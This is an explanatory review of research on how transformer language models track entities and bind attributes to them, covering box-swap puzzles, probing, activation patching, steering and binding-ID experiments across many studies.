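# Entity-based reasoning in language models: are internal representations of entities transformed during inference?

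## What would it mean for a language model to update its representation of an entity?

Entity tracking is the ability to distinguish the people, objects and places in a text, and to say what is true of each after something changes. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, needs this ability to follow a story, a game of chess or a long conversation. Much of the research uses puzzles about boxes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. The model has to say what is in Box R, which is now the sock.

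The answer is the sock, and fairly small models can get it right. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested four models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families on this puzzle. A Gemma model with nine billion parameters ranked the right object first almost every time, and a Llama model with three billion did so 71% of the time. It is harder to tell how the models reach this answer.

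Here, each box is an *entity*, its contents are an *attribute*, and the internal link that records which attribute belongs to which entity is a *binding*. The *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given point in the text. The swap changes the state from R–rabbit, S–sock, T–toy to R–sock, S–rabbit, T–toy. A model of the standard design does not literally rewrite its bindings to match, the way a person might cross out "rabbit" on an index card for box R, because of the order in which it processes text.

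### What the network stores, and where

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (64 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B). A layer reads a token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so later layers can still draw on what an early layer wrote. Researchers call this accumulating vector the *residual stream*. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the rule for the token at position $t$ as

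$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $\ell$ counts the layers. The MLP term (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one token's vector in isolation. All traffic between tokens goes through the attention term.

Each layer contains many *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position to another. A head multiplies every token's residual stream by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the receiving token $t$ with the key at each source token $s$, and weights the source by

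$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

with $d_k$ the length of the key vector. The head sums the values in those proportions, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys therefore settle where a head reads from, and values settle what it brings back. Suppose the box puzzle ends with the prompt "Answer:". If a head's query at that colon matches its key at the token "sock", the head can carry the identity of the word to the colon, and the last layers can turn it into the model's next word.

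Chatbots generally run on *decoder-only* transformers, which add one restriction. A token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: these models generate text from left to right, and when they do, the later tokens do not exist yet. During training the network enforces the same condition artificially, by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which brings its attention weight to zero. (Bidirectional encoders, an older family of models, let every token read the whole text.)

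In the boxes example, the activations at the token "rabbit" in the first sentence are the same whether or not a swap follows. Before the first layer, the token's vector depends only on the token and its position. After the first layer, it depends on the tokens up to and including "rabbit". The vectors at those tokens also don't depend on anything later in the text, so the same holds at every layer, and the swap comes later. Software that runs language models relies on this property. As the *Guide* notes, these programs save the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them, which reduces the work for each new token from an amount that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to it. If later text could change earlier activations, reusing the saved keys and values would produce wrong outputs.

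The rule also applies within a single sentence. In "Box R contains the rabbit", the letter R comes before the rabbit, so the vector at that R cannot encode what the box contains. Any binding between the two has to be encoded at "rabbit" or a later token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewords its version of the task for related reasons. Its sentences follow the form "The apple is in Box 0", where the object always precedes the box number, so the model has the whole fact available at the box number.

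Because nothing erases the record of "rabbit", an update must be a new record at a later token, a change from layer to layer at one token, or a different way of reading unchanged records.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

In the version closest to the index cards, the model keeps a *running state*, writing a complete and current record of the situation at the newest tokens after every event. Oh and Demberg call this a global state update, and compare it to the theory that human readers build a mental model of a described scene and revise it as they go. If the model works this way, then by the full stop after the swap, before any question, the residual stream should encode R–sock, S–rabbit and also T–toy, although nothing has happened to T. Tang and colleagues state the general requirement that some fixed-length representation, such as the vector at the last token, should let one recover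 the contents of every box, regardless of which box the question names. A running state would make lookup fast, since the model could look up any box in one step, but the model would have to carry every fact forward at every event, including the many that nobody will ask about.

A second possibility is that the model works out the box's contents only at the question, over successive layers. When it reaches "Box R contains the", it could recover R's original contents in its lower layers, apply the swap in the middle ones and arrive at the sock near the top. If this *layer-by-layer* account is right, then at the last token "rabbit in R" should be most readable in earlier layers than "sock in R", and a longer chain of swaps should produce more outdated states along the way. The number of layers would also limit how many swaps the model can track, because a model that takes its steps one after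 another needs at least one layer for each. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, the researcher Belinda Li suggests spending more computation on layers, whereas current practice is to have models write out more reasoning as text.

*Query-time assembly* also waits for the question, but skips the intermediate states. The original records stay in place, the swap sentence leaves a note of the event, and the model combines the relevant pieces only when it knows which box matters. Oh and Demberg give this idea an exact form, under the name retrieval conditioned rebinding. They suppose that each box shares an abstract tag, a *binding ID*, with its object: 0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock, 2 for T and the toy. The swap leaves those tags alone. It supplies a rule for reading them,

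$$\rho(0)=1,\qquad \rho(1)=0,\qquad \rho(2)=2$$

and the question about R triggers its use. R has tag 0, the rule turns 0 into 1, and the object with tag 1 is the sock. On this account the answer comes straight from the place where the text first mentions the sock, and no token before the question need encode the full new state.

Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might favour this kind of storage. A model processes a text before it has any information about what it will have to predict, so storing facts next to labels makes them easier to retrieve later. This is a reason to expect labelled records, but it does not settle whether the model also updates those records as the text continues, since a continuously updated state would be just as useful under the same conditions.

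These two accounts are easy to confuse because the swap sentence can leave a trace in both. They differ on whether that trace records the *event* ("R and S trade") or the *result* ("R has the sock, S the rabbit, T the toy"), so finding traces of the swap at its full stop would not decide between them. A better test, which Oh and Demberg include, is to move the vector at that full stop into a run with a different history and then ask about R, S and T in turn. If the vector holds the whole result, all three answers should match the run it came from.

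The remaining version concerns the *geometry* of the representations, meaning which vectors lie close to which. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when a model reads that "strawberry" is the name of a new product. Ideally the word's vector would move away from the fruit meaning. They place unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on an invented grid, show Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by moving from neighbour to neighbour, and check whether the words' vectors come to mirror the grid. *Fluid Representations In Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the approach to QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on the hypothesis that it refines its representations of a puzzle's entities as it reasons.

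For the boxes, this would mean that the vector at a mention of R after the swap differs systematically from the vector at its first mention. In a long story where R keeps trading with S and never with T, the vectors for R and S might become more similar. A single swap is probably too little to produce a clear shift. Under the causal rule, the vectors at earlier mentions stay fixed. Park and colleagues average each word's vectors over the 50 most recent tokens, so any new arrangement they see comes from new mentions. A shift of this kind is compatible with the other three accounts, because it concerns how a model encodes a fact, while they concern when and where the model works the fact out.

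### How researchers look inside

The simplest instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. To look for a running state, researchers could collect the vectors at the end of thousands of box stories and train a probe to predict which box holds the sock. Tang and colleagues use three kinds of probe, all applied to the activations at the last token before the answer. Global probes predict which of seven boxes holds a given object, or whether none does. Local probes predict only whether the object is in the box that the question names, and mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned the object. If the model keeps a running state, the global probes should succeed. If it assembles the answer at query time, the local probes should succeed and the global ones fail. Because most of the 100 possible objects are absent from any one story,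 a probe that always outputs "absent" would score high accuracy, so the team also reports accuracy over the mentioned objects alone.

In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy an activation from one run into the other, let the computation continue, and observe the output. For example, Box S might contain the sock in one story and a cup in another. Researchers copy the residual stream at "sock" in the first story, at a given layer, to the position of "cup" in the second. If the model then answers "sock" to the second story, the residual stream at that position and layer carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token shows how information moves from the text to the answer. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the output changes as the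 hypothesis predicts.

Copying a representation between two well-chosen puzzles can show what kind of information it carries. Oh and Demberg pair the original puzzle with a variant that lists Box S with an egg first and Box R with a tree second, again followed by a swap of the two. The correct answer is "sock" for the original and "egg" for the variant. If a representation from the variant is copied into the model's run on the original, the output should become "egg" if the representation contains the object itself, but "rabbit" if it contains an address, "the object listed first". "Rabbit" is wrong for both puzzles, and would be hard to explain any other way. Prakash and colleagues base much of their case on predictions of this type.

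Replacing a whole vector affects everything that depends on it, whereas *path patching* changes only what one component passes to another. Oh and Demberg run the puzzle once unchanged and once with the objects randomly reassigned. They then feed one head's output from the scrambled run into a single later head and record how far the probability of "sock" falls. They can patch the later head's query input to test whether the earlier head influences where the later head attends, or its value input to test whether the earlier head supplies the information retrieved there. By working backwards from the answer in this way, they identify a *circuit*, a small set of components that together carry out the task.

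In *steering*, researchers estimate a direction in the vector space that stands for some property and add it while the model runs, so the test itself needs no second story. For binding IDs, Oh and Demberg average a head's query vectors at the final colon over prompts where the correct tag is 0, do the same for tag 1, and subtract. They vary the words across 100 prompts so that features specific to any one object cancel out. In the running example the correct tag is 1, so steering from 1 towards 0 should change the answer from "sock" to "rabbit", and adding a random vector of the same size should have much less effect. Steering is useful where patching would change too much at once, but it is easy to steer too strongly. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, scaled their steering vectors down to a tenth after stronger ones seemed to destroy information they wanted to leave intact.

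### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a researcher's classifier can recover a fact from a vector, but later parts of the model may not read the vector in the same way. The fact may be a by-product of another computation, or the model may use it for some kinds of questions but not others.

Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B can represent information about an entity in places where it doesn't use it to answer a question. Given a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", their probes could decode Alice's trait from Bob's tokens as well as from her own. When they asked whether anyone on the list was tall, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's had virtually no effect. Patching Bob's tokens did shift the output when they asked who came after Alice, so whether the model uses a representation depends on the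 task.

Tang and colleagues found the same gap in CodeLlama-13B: the location where probes worked best was not the one the model relied on. They used stories in which someone removes an object from a box. Probes could detect the removal at both the word for the object and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. Yet the model still omitted the object from its answer when they erased this signal at the box number. The object reappeared in the answer when they erased the signal at the object word, in the earlier layers.

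A probe can sometimes read the correct fact from a model's activations even when the model outputs the wrong one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models dialogues in which a user revises a preference several times. When the models answered with an outdated value, a probe on the final layer, at the answer position, still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it between 3.2% and 6.4%, so the probe's flexibility does not explain the result.

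Interventions come closer to showing that a model uses a representation, but they have weaknesses too. Guo and colleagues moved their models towards the current value by steering the final layer, but they point out that this directly favours the right answer and may not affect whatever caused the mistake. A patch that doesn't change the output is ambiguous, because a backup component may have done the same job. Failed probes are also inconclusive, because most probes are linear and can miss a fact that the model encodes nonlinearly. If Tang and colleagues' mention probes succeed on the same vectors where the global probes fail, the vectors do contain readable information about the story's objects, and the failure is evidence about how the model organises that information.

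## What first suggested that models keep track of entities, and how well do they do it?

An early language model did keep something like an index card for each entity, because its designers built it that way. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models*, started from a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries one summary vector forward. They gave it an extra vector for every entity in the text. In a story that opens "John wanted to go to the coffee shop", John has one vector and the coffee shop another. When the model reaches a later "he", it decides whether the word refers to an entity, picks John from the entities so far, and revises John's vector:

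$$\delta_t=\sigma(h_t^\top W_\delta\, e_{t-1}),\qquad u=\delta_t\, e_{t-1}+(1-\delta_t)\,h_t,\qquad e_t=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's summary of the text up to word $t$, and $e_{t-1}$ is John's old vector. The learned matrix $W_\delta$ and the squashing function $\sigma$ produce a number $\delta_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the old vector the model keeps. The coffee shop's vector doesn't change until the text mentions the coffee shop again. The model predicts the next word from its summary of the text and the vector of the most recently mentioned entity.

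The extra vectors slightly reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next word, from 134.8 for a plain recurrent network to 131.6. But Ji and colleagues needed training text with labels showing which phrases refer to the same entity. An ordinary transformer has no vectors set aside for entities and learns from unlabelled text, so if it tracks entities, it has to learn to do so by itself.

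### Reading a beaker's contents from its description

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, argued that ordinary models learn to keep track of entities. They studied BART and T5, two transformers that each have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The versions they probed have 139 million and 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

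Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to continue two kinds of text and then froze their weights. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 1 green") and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The models learned to predict the next instruction, and nothing after the opening list stated what any beaker contained. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks things up.

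The probe had to recover those contents. For each beaker $b$, Li and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the tokens of its opening description, giving $\bar{x}_b$. They also ran every candidate fact, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", through the same encoder to get a vector for the fact. The probe then chose the amount $v$ and colour $c$ whose vector best matched a linear transformation of the beaker's vector:

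$$(\hat v,\hat c)=\arg\max_{v,c}\ \mathrm{embed}(v,c,b)\cdot(W\bar{x}_b+\beta)$$

Only $W$ and $\beta$ are learned, so the probe has little capacity to compute the effects of the instructions itself. In TextWorld, a similar probe labelled each fact true, false or unknown, because the player may not have visited every room. The scores below are the percentages of entities for which the probe predicted every fact correctly.

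| What the prediction rests on | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

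T5 did nearly as well without fine-tuning, so most of the information the probe could read came from general training on text. Recovering a whole situation was much harder. The probe on T5 got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time, and every fact in a TextWorld game right 53.8% of the time.

In Alchemy, it also mattered which words were probed. The probe did best on the words of a beaker's own description, especially the colour word, and barely beat the 32.4% guessing baseline when Li and colleagues applied it to another beaker's description. The choice mattered less in TextWorld, where probing mentions of the wrong entity lowered the score by only one to three points.

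They then edited the representations to test whether the models use them. They took two texts with the same opening list, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. The model had read no text with this combination, but if the vectors encode the beakers' states, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that use either. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

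These results depend on the encoders of BART and T5 reading in both directions, which lets their representation of a beaker's description at the start of a text reflect an instruction at the end. A probe on the same description could not find the outcome in a decoder-only model, where tokens cannot draw on later ones. Tang and colleagues found that the decoder-only models they studied gather the relevant facts only at the last token, once the question is clear.

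### How much of this was tracking?

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results by sorting the beakers according to what had happened to them. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% belonged to beakers that had held liquid and ended up empty. For many of these, an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to determine the final state, whatever the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the opening list with later events. The probe was right on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones.

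Li and colleagues had reported a milder result in their appendix. Their probe on BART was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. The two analyses are compatible because about two thirds of the changed beakers ended up empty, so a probe that detects empty beakers and little else could get more than half of the changed ones right. The errors also fit this explanation, since 63.2% of the BART probe's wrong predictions were "empty".

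The linear probe may have missed information that the vectors contain in a nonlinear form. Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same kind of encoder vectors, and it got every beaker right in 53.5% of texts, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe and none for a randomly initialised network. But a decoder of that size can do some of the tracking itself, so the gap doesn't show how much the encoder had already computed.

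Kim and Schuster also found shortcuts in the other two experiments. Many TextWorld facts are the same in every game (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom), and guessing the most common answer in the training data scores 88.5%. The probe's 96.9% is less impressive compared with that score than with the baselines in the table. In the editing experiment, the transplanted beaker was always one that someone had just drained. The edits show that the decoder uses a signal of emptiness in the beaker's description, but not that the description encodes an arbitrary new state, such as four units of brown liquid after a pour and a mix.

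### The box task and the role of code

To remove these shortcuts, Kim and Schuster designed the box task that much later work builds on. Each story has seven boxes, up to three objects per box, and twelve random operations that put an object into a box, take one out, or move one between boxes. The stories draw on 100 everyday nouns, and any operation that empties a box names its contents. After each operation, the model completes a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

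They reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box, which distinguishes copying the first sentence from tracking changes to the box's contents. They also set a demanding baseline that randomly picks up to three of the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents of the boxes. Only a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat the baseline, and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to a box. It kept most of this ability when the worked examples in its prompt used different wording and different objects from the test. Its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as changes accumulated when the task included operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which can't be interpreted without tracking what is in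 Box 2. GPT-4 did considerably better on all versions of the task, though its accuracy also declined with more changes.

Small models could learn the task when trained on it. T5 became nearly perfect on new stories of the same kind, whereas an identical network without pretraining almost always answered that the box was empty. Even when T5 had trained only on stories with up to two operations, it answered more than 45% of the longer cases correctly. T5 had evidently learned something useful in pretraining, even if it could not apply it to boxes without further training.

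Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code explained the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since understanding a program requires tracking the values of its variables. All the GPT-3.5 models they tested had been trained on code as well as text, and they outperformed the GPT-3 models, including those with additional training on human feedback. But OpenAI had released few details about either family, so other differences could have mattered.

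*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea by comparing open base models with versions trained further on code. Code Llama tracked entities better than Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder did better than DeepSeek at seven billion. The gains were small for the seven-billion Llama pair and for Google's Gemma. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on two trillion additional tokens, four times as many as Code Llama, which may explain why it improved so much for a model of its size.

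Training on mathematics, another highly structured kind of text, made little difference. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 45.5% on boxes that had changed at least once, and a version with additional mathematical training scored 47.9%. However, some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison is uneven. The best result in the study was 64.9%, from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with both code and instruction training, but that figure no longer reflects what language models can do.

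### Small models, human readers and short stories

A model may fail the box task because the task resembles executing a program. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the box task with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is. The simplest stories have one object and one place, and the hardest have four of each. Drożdż and Heilbron also gave the stories to 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer.

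They measured tracking in two ways. In the *explicit* task, a person or model had to name the object's location. In the *implicit* task, people chose between two options, while the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations, one in which Sophia picks up the key from the correct place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. The implicit measure suits base models, which are not trained to answer questions and may track the location but fail to name it when asked.

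The human readers were right 75.3% of the time on the explicit task and 79.3% on the implicit one, even after the researchers excluded those who scored below 50% on a task. Their explicit accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the most complex ones they saw. The number of things to track seems to have caused the drop, since accuracy did not vary significantly with how recently the story had mentioned the object.

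The models came from two open families, Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion to 32 billion), plus Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On the implicit task, the smallest Pythia model scored 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the largest scored 89.6%. Pythia reached the human level at 410 million parameters. Llama and Qwen, the two largest models, stayed near 100% on both tasks at every level of complexity.

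Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, raised the explicit accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52 percentage points. It did not improve their implicit accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 78.0% in the one-billion-parameter model. A small model's wrong answer can therefore reflect difficulty with the question format, which may partly explain the failures of early models on the box task. After instruction tuning, explicit accuracy still ranged from 55.3% for the one-billion-parameter model to 93.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

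Drożdż and Heilbron also checked whether the models relied on where objects usually belong. They replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "gallel", or with the names of unlikely objects such as a volcano, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original.

Even so, these stories require much less of a model than the boxes do. In the examples Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer to the explicit question is always the last place named in the sentence that last mentions the object. A model could find that sentence and read off the place without representing the rest of the room. Some of the implicit examples are easier still, because the wrong continuation names a place the story never mentioned. A box's contents after several operations can't be read from one sentence, because different sentences may have added or removed different objects.

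This difference in difficulty may explain why a model with 410 million parameters does so well here while much larger ones failed on the boxes. It also makes it hard to tell whether models need to train on code to track entities. Pythia learned mostly from ordinary text, but its training data includes some code, so Drożdż and Heilbron could not separate the effects of the two.

The comparison with people is also complicated because a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers, whereas the human readers had limited time. Kim and Schuster had suggested that a fair comparison would let people reread the text after hearing the question, and they reported no trouble solving their own box puzzles that way. The models may therefore do better more because they have access to the text than because of how well they represent it.

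Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, already made too few errors for the test to show where their tracking fails. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so short stories with a few moves are too easy to show the limits of current models.

### Small changes of wording

Conversations are less orderly than stories about boxes, because people answer indirectly and leave things unsaid. The *PRAGWORLD* benchmark (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests whether models can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation both before and after a small edit changes its facts. In one example, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the edit changes the reply from "he didn't" to "he did". Other edits swap two objects, change a number, replace "all" with "some" or "and" with "or", or insert an implausible detail.

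The main score, *robust accuracy*, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers the original and all its altered versions correctly. On the 500 conversations the researchers edited by hand, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 49.0% each. GPT-3.5 scored 42.9%. The other models were also fairly small, at 0.5 to 16 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about frontier models.

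The altered conversations were barely harder than the originals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.5% of the original questions correctly and 72.1% of the altered ones. Its robust score is much lower because its mistakes fall on different versions of the same conversation, which suggests that many of its correct answers did not come from reliably tracking the facts. Several models also strongly favoured one answer. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 98.7% of the questions whose answer was "no", but only 17.0% of those whose answer was "yes".

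Some of the errors may have little to do with entities. If a speaker changes "all grapefruits are in the playroom" to "some", the model has to infer that the rest are elsewhere to be marked correct on the benchmark, although "some" doesn't strictly imply this. A model that takes the word literally is marked wrong even if it has kept track of every grapefruit.

A simpler test by the same team measures tracking more directly. They cut off 15 conversations at successive points and asked models about the people and objects mentioned so far. GPT-3.5 was right 86.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 85.2%, while Llama-3.2-1B was near chance at 52.2%. Vashistha and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on automatically generated conversations. This raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy to 72.0% on the same questions and improved robust accuracy on the hand-edited set for every model they trained.

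### What the vector for a name contains

To follow an entity through a text, a model also has to recognise it under different names and tell it apart from others with the same name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined this in GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B. The researchers collected many mentions of real people, places and organisations and tested whether the vectors for mentions of the same entity form a cluster separate from the others. Their score rises as a cluster contains fewer mentions of other entities and more of the entity's own mentions, and it reaches 1 when the separation is perfect.

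The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 overall on ambiguous names, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state. They scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities with several names, and lowest when the names had almost nothing in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same basketball team. The models rely on context to separate entities that share a name, and this separation develops early. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32.

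Because these models can't use later words to determine which Georgia is meant, Sakata and colleagues gave them each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy. The vector for a first mention in ordinary text may be much less distinct. The researchers also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities, which favours clean clusters. Older word vectors that ignore context still scored far lower after the same reduction, so the method alone doesn't produce the result.

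Many names span several tokens, and researchers often assume that the last token's vector represents the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this with a technique they call the Entity Lens. They took the vector at the end of a name, for example at "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it back into the same model, which they left unchanged, along with a second vector they had trained to make the model write out the name. They tried this on Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models with up to about seven billion parameters.

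The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly from that single vector, and names common in training data were the easiest to recover. When Morand and colleagues repeated the test on arbitrary three-token sequences, Phi-2 recovered only 9%, so models seem to treat names as units, unlike other strings of words.

When the original text was also available, Phi-2's accuracy on names rose from 64% to 93%, while its accuracy on arbitrary sequences reached only 19%. So the last token's vector often lacks the full name but usually contains enough for the model to find the name in the text and copy it.

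## How does a model record which attribute belongs to which entity?

As well as recognising the names in a text, a model has to keep track of which facts belong to which name. This is the *binding problem*, which psychologists also study in human perception. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. Representations of Alice, Bob, France and Thailand are not enough to determine who lives in Bangkok, because the same four would fit a text in which Alice and Bob had changed places. The pairing of names with countries exists only in this text, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to record it in its activations as it processes the text.

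Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models usually link "Thailand" to "Bob" in a less direct way than including a copy of "Bob" in the vector at "Thailand".

### A tag shared by name and country

In this account, the model gives each pair a binding ID, like the tags in the box puzzle: 0 for Alice and France, and 1 for Bob and Thailand. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bob, then recalls from training that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok. The tag contains no information about Bob or Thailand. If another text mentioned Carol and Peru as its second pair, they would also get tag 1.

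Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b. They first checked *factorizability*, meaning that the activations at a country contain the country and its tag but nothing else that matters for the answer. They ran the model on a second text with different people, in which Carol and Peru might come first, and copied the activations at "Peru" over those at "France". They also froze the activations at the later tokens in the text, so that the copying could not change them. If the vector at "Peru" contains tag 0, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Lima, whereas if it contained a copy of "Carol", no country would be linked to Alice.

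The model gave the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly for the new name. It then assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities when asked about Alice.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested *position independence*, meaning whether the model can match a name to its country without relying on the country being a few words after the name. LLaMA models add position information only when attention compares two tokens, so it is possible to change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. When the apparent positions of the two names were gradually shifted until they had traded places, the answers barely changed. Shifting the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless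 of the question. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a separate bias and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

### Exchanging the tags

The simplest way to combine a word with a tag is to add two vectors. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the hypothesis is

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the activation, $f$ represents the word and $b$ is the tag. Names and countries have separate tag vectors, which the model can recognise as a match. The vector at "France" is then $f_A(\text{France})+b_A(0)$, and the vector at "Thailand" is $f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(1)$.

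Researchers can't observe a tag vector by itself, but they can estimate the difference between two of them. Feng and Steinhardt took 500 samples with varying countries and averaged the difference between the activations at the second country and at the first. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves $\Delta_A=b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the tags:

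$$f_A(\text{France})+b_A(0)+\Delta_A=f_A(\text{France})+b_A(1)$$

$$f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(1)-\Delta_A=f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(0)$$

Alice still has tag 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer supported by the text.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
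|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Each intervention reverses the answers on its own. Applying both should restore the original answers if the interventions exchange tags, but should do even more harm if they merely damage the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

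The model also uses the altered tags in further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the question includes the statement that the person living in Paris likes tan, along with similar facts about other cities, and asks which colour someone likes. LLaMA-65b was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. Exchanging one set of tags reduced these figures to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both sets restored them to 71% and 77%.

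Tags from one kind of text also work in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added tags estimated from other texts. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes brought accuracy to 71%. Tags from sentences that list both names before both countries ("respectively") brought it to 87%, almost the same as the 88% from the task's own tags. This suggests that a tag does more than mark which words share a sentence. The interventions worked better in the larger models of both families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia.

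Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task given to Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model. The text assigns letters to the options "Negative" and "Positive" before showing a film review. They replaced the activations at the ends of the option words with those from a text with the letters reversed, and this was enough to reverse the letters the model chose. "Negative" was the first option in both texts, so abstract tags would have been the same in both, and replacing the activations should have changed nothing. The model had apparently stored the letter itself with each option.

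### The tag mostly records order

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the numbers 0 and 1 are just labels for two distinguishable tags. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the numbers correspond to the order in which the text introduces things.

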